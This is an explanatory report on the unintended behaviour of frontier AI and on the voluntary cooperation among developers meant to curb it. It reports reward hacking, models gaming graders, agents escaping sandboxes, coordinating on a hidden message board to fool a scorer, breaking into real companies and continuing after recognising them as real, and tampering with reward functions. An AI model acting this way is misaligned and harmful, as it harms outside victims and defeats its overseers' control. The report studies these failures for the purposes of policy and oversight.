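# Can cooperation among closed AI developers guard against unintended behaviour?

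## Closed AI development and the risk of unintended behaviour

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models, and they do much of the work out of public view. A closed developer sells access to its model but keeps the weights (the numbers inside the model that are set by training), training data and methods private. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run.

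Unintended behaviour is anything a model does that its developer did not want and did not deliberately train it to do. In 2026 all four companies confirmed that their models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests. Many people at these companies now argue that competitors should cooperate to prevent worse incidents. Industry coordination here means any arrangement in which competing developers share safety information, follow common practices or accept joint limits.

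### How training produces behaviour nobody chose

A model's behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from hand-written rules. Developers first train a large neural network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it wide knowledge. Much of the model's behaviour then takes shape during post-training, as OpenAI notes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident described below. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually automated) scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make whatever earned a high score more likely. Many of the tasks are now long jobs for agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line over many steps without a person directing each one.

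A grader can check that a program passes its tests or that an answer matches the key, but it cannot check everything the developer cares about, so training strengthens a high-scoring attempt whether or not the model did the work honestly. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game from a decade ago in which the agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. In a more worrying recent case at OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had become more common during a training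 run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of how often training tasks are themselves at fault. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for various defects. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors.

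Anthropic also tested the reverse by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that a model could game. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did nothing as severe. This is fairly direct evidence that a habit of cheating on tasks can spread into other conduct, although it comes from one company's models in simulated settings. But it does not fully explain unintended behaviour. When Anthropic searched its training for the source of the faulty reasoning in a real incident, it found no single root cause, and the rate of such reasoning had not risen during reinforcement learning (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026).

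### The incidents of 2026

Unintended behaviour differs from misuse, in which a person directs a model to do harm. As an example of misuse, O'Brien (2026) reported in *‘It’s here’* that in May 2026 Google disrupted a criminal group that was trying to use AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Nobody wanted the harm in the incidents below, but the distinction is less clear because the developers had told their models to attack something. The incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can break into computers. In these evaluations, the developer switches off some safeguards so that the result reflects the model's full ability, and relies on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the model.

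**OpenAI.** In July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI brought in staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions elsewhere. The outside investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Either way, the attack was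 pointless, because the agents already had a way to produce the answers and OpenAI's version of the test did not include the extra check they expected.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, over activity inside its network. It linked that activity to the intrusion the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began. But the warning signs had begun much earlier, in late May, when an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the same evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy, and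 in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, the earliest from April. A further search in August found a fourth, from January. All four happened in test environments built by one contractor. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

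- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped once it concluded that they were real.
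- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

Anthropic found all of these cases itself. The two victims it managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. It published the first three cases on 30 July and the fourth in September, about eight months after it happened.

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between what a model pursues and what its developer wants. Its researchers then reran Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They also reran the research model that had stopped on its own, and on most reruns it did not stop. By September Anthropic was describing "biased reasoning"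 and "recklessness", and it conceded that it had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had the transcripts all along and still took six weeks to revise its explanation, and an outsider with only the July account could not have reached the same conclusion.

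**Meta.** Citing people familiar with the matter, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed a breach on 5 August. Its evaluation partner was Irregular, which had also run Anthropic's tests, and again a configuration error had left the internet accessible. Meta said it was still investigating and would publish more once it had the facts (Ticong, 2026, *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether Meta's internal safeguards were adequate, regardless of what its contractor had done.

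**Google.** In May 2026 Gemini entered the systems of three companies during another Irregular exercise, in which the fictional target again shared its name with a real company. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other two. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, after a newspaper had the story.

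Similar failures at four companies are weaker evidence of a common cause in frontier training than the count suggests. Anthropic, Meta and Google shared a contractor and, by Irregular's own account, the same security problems, so their cases are hardly independent. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to find and exploit a flaw to get online. Still, an open connection explains only how the models reached real systems, not why Opus 4.7 kept acting against a company it had identified as real. The explanation for that has to come from what training had taught it.

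### What outsiders cannot see

Almost everything known about these events comes from the companies or from people they gave access. A closed developer's training data and reward design are private, so nobody outside Anthropic could have counted its defective tasks. Internal test results are also private unless the company publishes them. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, is private too, and often happens before or without public release. The model that drove the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, so no customer would have come across it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep certain records and give them to incident investigators on request. One of the most useful is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

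Developers can most easily keep quiet about near misses and lesser incidents. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks when outside researchers documented it, and said it had not disclosed it because the behaviour was similar to cases it had already shared. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered such events. OpenAI has since begun publishing incidents under a voluntary framework. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that two incidents in the October batch, both of which OpenAI rated "critical", had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months.

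Voluntary publication also distorts comparisons between companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts do not show that Anthropic's models behave worst. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or catch.

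Closed development keeps information from both the public and rival developers, which creates two separate problems. The public, including legislators and potential victims, cannot judge a risk it does not hear about, and rivals that hide their failures from each other repeat them. Irregular's faulty test environments caused problems for one company's models after another from January onwards, and OpenAI's public statement about a different failure prompted Anthropic to investigate. Solving one problem may not solve the other. A private channel between the companies could have warned Google sooner without informing the public. Conversely, a company may be willing to show its reward design to an auditor but not to a competitor.

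### Four levels of coordination

Proposals for coordination vary widely in how much commitment they require. The least demanding is information sharing, in which companies tell one another about incidents, software flaws and training failures, and each decides how to respond. Some of this already happens in public. For example, Anthropic used the details that OpenAI had published to build simulations for testing its own models. Companies can share information more privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

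Common standards go further, because a company that adopts them gives up some freedom over its own methods. After its incidents, Anthropic asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, including a sealed sandbox, a check that each task has a solution, and live monitoring. These terms apply only to Anthropic's partners, whereas a common standard would apply the same terms to its competitors. OpenAI conceded, in a statement that Calcalist quoted, that the industry has no clear standard for disclosing misalignment that appears in training, testing or use. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

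A closed developer can let outsiders check its models for unwanted behaviour. In cross-testing, another developer examines the model; in an audit, an independent body does, sometimes through embedded assessors with continuing access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies took part on lenient terms, since any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it. METR also writes that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement calls, including which redactions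 it contested.

The most demanding commitment is a joint limit on pace, under which developers agree to slow or stop specified work on stated conditions. Anthropic distinguishes this from pacing within one company, where managers put safety ahead of speed. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack was of the second kind, and by its own account it brought significant cost and delay to frontier research. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories say that competitive pressure prevents any single lab from slowing down on its own, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A limit agreed among the American companies would face the same problem, since it would not bind the Chinese developers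 whose open-weight models are catching up.

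## What the companies have agreed so far

Since July 2023 the leading developers have made a series of voluntary joint safety promises. Some are little more than statements of principle, but one is a working channel through which competitors share confidential reports. The older promises predate the break-ins of 2026 and deal mostly with misuse, such as a terrorist asking a model for help with a pathogen. How well they cover unintended behaviour depends on their wording.

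### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had accepted eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised to red-team their models before major public releases, by having staff and outside experts attack them to find dangerous abilities and faults. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased weights against theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and publish the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The remaining commitments concerned labels for AI-generated content, research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

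Little of what the companies agreed concerned unintended behaviour. The subjects for red-teaming included whether a model could copy itself and what it could do when connected to tools. But the promises on testing and reporting covered only public releases of models more powerful than any already on the market. The prototype behind the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, so a company could have fully kept both promises without telling anyone that such a model existed.

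Eight more companies signed in September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) records Apple's signature, which brought the total to 16. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on much the same subjects came into force. Nobody was assigned to inspect the companies, and the commitments included no penalty or enforcement procedure. A company that broke its public promise might in principle face action under US consumer law for deceiving its customers.

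One of the promises, to set up or join a forum for developing shared standards, did lead to an institution. Five days after making it, four of the companies announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum develops common practices and supports research on AI safety. Its founding mandate, quoted in its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, also calls for it to establish "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about risks. The Forum has no regulatory power over its members.

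### Thresholds at Seoul

The next set of promises covered development as well as release. At a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was much more international than the first seven, and included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Four more companies signed later.

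Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework commits the company to assessing its model for severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company sets thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced. It explains which safeguards would keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if they are not enough. If no safeguard would be enough, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

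That last promise is probably the closest the industry has come to an agreed limit on development, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. If two signatories built equally dangerous models, one could stop development and the other could continue without either breaking its promise.

The signatories also agreed to explain publicly how they were carrying out the commitments. They could withhold details that would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Governments could expect a fuller account but gained no right to inspect anything.

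### How the Forum passes information between rivals

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement on sharing safety information, which the Forum announced on 28 March. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data.
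- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A report might describe who is likely to try and by what route.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and "model autonomy".

Suppose that Microsoft finds a jailbreak that might also work on other companies' models. It first has to place the finding in one of the three categories, because the agreement covers nothing else. It can then send the other signatories a description and the prompts themselves, using legal and technical arrangements that the Forum built for this purpose. Microsoft doesn't have to share the finding, because the agreement is voluntary. The Forum says it "enables signatories to share".

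Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information with one another. In May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum tries to get the information to the teams that work on the relevant risk. The arrangement does not include governments, academics or the public. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with non-member companies, and in May it was still working on that and exploring what it might share with governments.

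A company that receives a report may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. These include improving its tests, strengthening its safeguards and preparing an incident response plan. The company may also change how it trains a model, for example by generating artificial training data to close a known safety gap. The restriction matters because a report on one company's weakness could be commercially useful to its competitors. The exchanges are confidential, and the Forum says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

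The members have used shared information to write guidance and build test datasets on dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. Some of the results may eventually reach people outside the Forum, but the Forum considers some of its tools too sensitive to publish.

In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it added that these exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither account gives the number of reports or describes a particular fix, so outsiders have little evidence of how much the exchanges have achieved.

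What the companies have agreed mainly covers outside threats, not unintended behaviour. The examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody attacking or tricking a model, and the results the Forum has described concern misuse. Still, the wording could cover some unintended behaviour. A habit of cheating learned in training could count as a weakness that compromises a model's intended functionality, and "model autonomy" could include an agent's ability to operate for long periods without human control. But an ability is different from a tendency to use it, so a company could tell its competitors that a new model is good at escaping from sandboxes without mentioning that the model had escaped from one, or what in the training had encouraged it to try.

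The same uncertainty affects near misses. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and based on trust, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. It argues that near misses and early warnings generally belong in voluntary channels, and that taking part in those channels should not trigger a duty to report, because companies would then share less. This concern is reasonable, but the Forum's preferred design could leave authorities uninformed. The message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May was the kind of early sign the Forum has in mind, and under this design competitors might have been told about it in confidence without the authorities being notified.

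The Forum also objects to reporting deadlines so short that a company must explain an incident before it has properly analysed the cause. Anthropic's change of mind about its own incidents lends some support to this objection. A reporting system could address the problem by having companies give notice promptly and submit their analysis later.

### The plan for a standards authority

By the summer of 2026 the US government was making its own voluntary arrangements with developers. CGTN (2026) reported that President Trump had signed an executive order in June under which companies would share advanced models with the government. In early August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the framework's terms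 stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers. These arrangements are between each company and the government, and don't set common rules that competitors write and apply to one another.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI rather than a new federal agency. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The date and outline come from 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. In mid-September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

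The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. White House officials drafted an executive order to create one, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further. The two accounts are compatible, and both relay the same original report.

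Citing people familiar with the matter, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the companies were going ahead with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

SAFA would have four main functions:

- It would support third-party safety testing before a developer deploys a model.
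- It would write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice.
- It would accredit the people and organisations that audit models and laboratories.

The third of these could matter a lot for the Seoul commitments. Each company now decides what its promise to assess severe risks requires, and a common standard could specify which tests it must run and when. Reporting rules could do something similar for unintended behaviour if they covered events inside a company as well as harm to customers. The published outlines don't go into that much detail.

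In late September, the working group still had much else to decide, including whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to do all that was needed. The group had not worked out how SAFA and the center would divide the testing.

The companies had also not agreed on membership or on which models would count as frontier models. 李 reports that the group did not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open-weight models in the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The first round would therefore leave out one of the four companies that confirmed break-ins in 2026.

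The leadership was also undecided. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Other people under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The group had not yet contacted some of the people on the list.

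The most important gap concerned enforcement. Stan notes that the companies had not said what powers SAFA would have. Modelling a body on FINRA does not necessarily give it FINRA's power to discipline members. SAFA does not appear to have launched by the first week of December 2026, but the companies' target date had not yet passed.

### The White House accord

Five days after the news about SAFA, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had made "super intelligence" the official term for AI that same day. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment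 on Frontier Responsibilities" and quotes much of its text.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control and audit. The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. These controls are to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Next, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

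The phrase about hacking matters because no earlier joint commitment had named this kind of unintended behaviour so directly. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the phrase with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The layers also address a weakness those incidents exposed. At OpenAI, on-call staff had let the evaluation continue after an early alert. A separate team with the authority to check how people handled such alerts might have decided differently.

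But the accord leaves each company a lot of freedom. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the four layers do not define independence or specify what the auditor may see. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, and no layer requires the company to publish them or share them with the other signatories. The layers also do not mention contractors, although one contractor's faulty test environments contributed to three companies' incidents.

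The accord describes every company as "responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is a fair summary of its approach. The promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices is more relevant to cooperation between the companies. SAFA's plan to accredit auditors could supply the definition of independence that the accord lacks.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to put its measures into law. The lack of new requirements may help explain why Zuckerberg and Huang were willing to sign it after opposing a government-backed standards body. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David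 Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord and the Forum also have different members. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both. Amazon and Microsoft take part in the Forum's information sharing but did not sign the accord. xAI and Nvidia signed it but were not Forum members in May. So xAI has promised to control its models but does not belong to the channel its main competitors use to warn one another.

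### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent text is also the most general. In September 2026 King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December.

*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), in the Ghanaian newspaper the New Statesman, lists all ten principles. Several concern the benefits of AI, including better education, fulfilling work and a fair distribution of gains and burdens. The principles most relevant to unintended behaviour are that "prudence at the frontier is common sense", that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". ABC News' *King Charles III and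 tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) paraphrases the accountability principle as a requirement that humans always stay in control. That is a stronger promise, because a company can accept responsibility for what its model did after losing control of it.

It is unclear whether any company has formally agreed to the Dumfries House Principles. Some headlines describe them as an agreement among technology companies, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says only that participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere contributed to them. It also quotes George Osborne of OpenAI welcoming the principles. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) notes that they have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement.

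Constantin (2026) explains in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the Ditchley principles offer values and limits against which companies and governments can judge their choices. Ditchley did not set out to design a regulatory system. The principles may have some use as a standard for public criticism, but they are too broad for anyone to test whether a company has complied.

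### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Members | What they promised | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Red-teaming before major releases, protection of weights, sharing of risk information, public reports on new models | Each company, with some outside red-teamers | No stated penalty |
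| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | A published safety framework with risk thresholds, and no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep a model below them | Each company, which also sets its own thresholds | No stated penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum information sharing, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Voluntary, confidential sharing of vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, for safety and security uses only | No outside checker announced | No penalty announced |
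| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an external audit and board oversight, with regular meetings on standards | An auditor that the company chooses, reporting to its board | The board committee sees that problems are fixed; no legal penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Contributors from several companies, but no signatories | Ten general principles, including prudence at the frontier and human accountability | Nobody | Nothing beyond public criticism |
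| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; wider membership undecided | Standards for testing and incident reporting, and accreditation of auditors | Accredited auditors, and possibly SAFA itself | Not set out |

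## The case for cooperation among a few companies

The agreements so far are voluntary and loose, but many people in the industry think competitors could do much more together. Their argument has five premises:

1. Unintended behaviour by one company's model can harm everyone, including developers who were careful.
2. Competition rewards companies that skip safety work to move faster.
3. Only a few companies are at the frontier, so an agreement among them is feasible.
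4. Those companies alone know enough about training frontier models to write good rules for it.
5. Governments move too slowly to write the rules in time.

If all five premises are true, the leading developers should agree on common safety practices now rather than wait for a law. Few people defend the argument in exactly this form. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts several of the premises but still wants binding regulation.

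### How competition can erode safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explained how competition could reduce safety even at companies that care about it. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

Companies usually have an incentive to make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. These pressures are probably weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and regulators may do little better. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product, much as a car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. And a disaster could cost more than the company responsible can pay.

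Competition makes this worse. Suppose several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish will earn the most. If one company cuts its testing to go faster, its chance of winning rises and its competitors' chances fall, so they have a reason to cut testing too. If they all do, each ends up in roughly the same position in the race, but with a more dangerous system. Askell and colleagues therefore call this a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating.

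"Cooperating" here means keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level, and companies can do this while still competing on everything else. The distinction matters because some collective action problems are good for the public. In a price war, for example, companies lose money but customers pay less, and competition law exists partly to keep companies under that kind of pressure. But when companies race to cut investment in safety, the public loses too.

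Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make safety failures expensive for them. This explanation supports outside enforcement at least as much as it supports voluntary agreements.

The argument also assumes that being first brings an advantage, which may not be true. A company that enters a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The paper explicitly analyses more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

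### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues use a simple game to show when a company has reason to cooperate. Two companies each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. Let *p* be the probability, in the first company's view, that the second will be careful. The first company's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it hurries alone and *d* if both hurry. It should be careful when

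*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Suppose *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 1. Being careful is then worth 4*p* and hurrying is worth 2*p* + 1, so the company should be careful if it thinks the chance that its competitor will be careful is above one half. If a shared safety tool raises *b* to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third. But if hurrying alone becomes worth 5, because the winner takes more of the market, hurrying is the better choice however much the company trusts its competitor.

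The five factors that make cooperation likelier correspond to the five quantities in the formula.

| Factor | What changes | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises: the company is more confident that its competitor will be careful | Developers explain their plans and let outsiders examine their work |
| Shared upside | *a* rises: both gain more from being careful | Customers pay more for safe systems |
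| Low exposure | *b* rises: a company loses less by being careful alone | Developers share solutions to safety problems |
| Low advantage | *c* falls: a company gains less by hurrying alone | Fines and damages reduce the profit from unsafe systems |
| Shared downside | *d* falls: both do worse if both hurry | Customers pay less for unsafe systems |

A close race makes cooperation harder, because saving a little time can decide who wins. OpenAI addressed this in its 2018 charter with an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

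Real companies meet repeatedly, so each can reward or punish what the other did last time, which makes cooperation more likely. But the game also leaves out some important difficulties. Companies can be careful to different degrees, disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, or be careless by accident. The break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta began with configuration errors at a shared contractor, which look more like accidental carelessness than a decision to trade safety for speed. Sharing information could help prevent such mistakes even if the incentives stay the same.

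### Four strategies for cooperation

Askell and colleagues propose that companies first correct false beliefs about AI development, including the belief that their interests conflict more than they do. It also helps if each company knows that the others share its concerns. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which he wrote "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

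They also recommend joint research on tools that many developers could use, such as methods of verifying what a system can do, shared benchmarks, and datasets for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum's test datasets are a modest example. Closed development limits this kind of cooperation because a company's code and results are often hard to separate from its product plans.

The third strategy is to open more of AI development to oversight. Companies could do this in stages, each revealing a little more as the others do the same, so that no company has to take a large risk at any one step. Full openness would be neither safe nor necessary.

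Finally, companies and governments can reward high standards and penalise low ones. The rewards could include public praise, money or early access to new computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later proposed a similar incentive that would extend to countries. His proposed forum would make AI technology available to the nations and companies that joined and followed its rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

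### How well the evidence supports the premises

**Shared harm.** The incidents of 2026 harmed outsiders. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents broke into a second company, Modal Labs, as well as Hugging Face. Harm to careful developers would give them a selfish reason to cooperate, but there is less evidence of it. Here *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) relies largely on a forecast. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Careful AI companies could hardly escape the effects. He also thinks every frontier developer should behave as though the Hugging Face attack had been its own failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry.

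The main evidence of competitive pressure is testimony from people inside the companies, such as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". These people know their employers well, but the claim also gives their employers an excuse not to stop.

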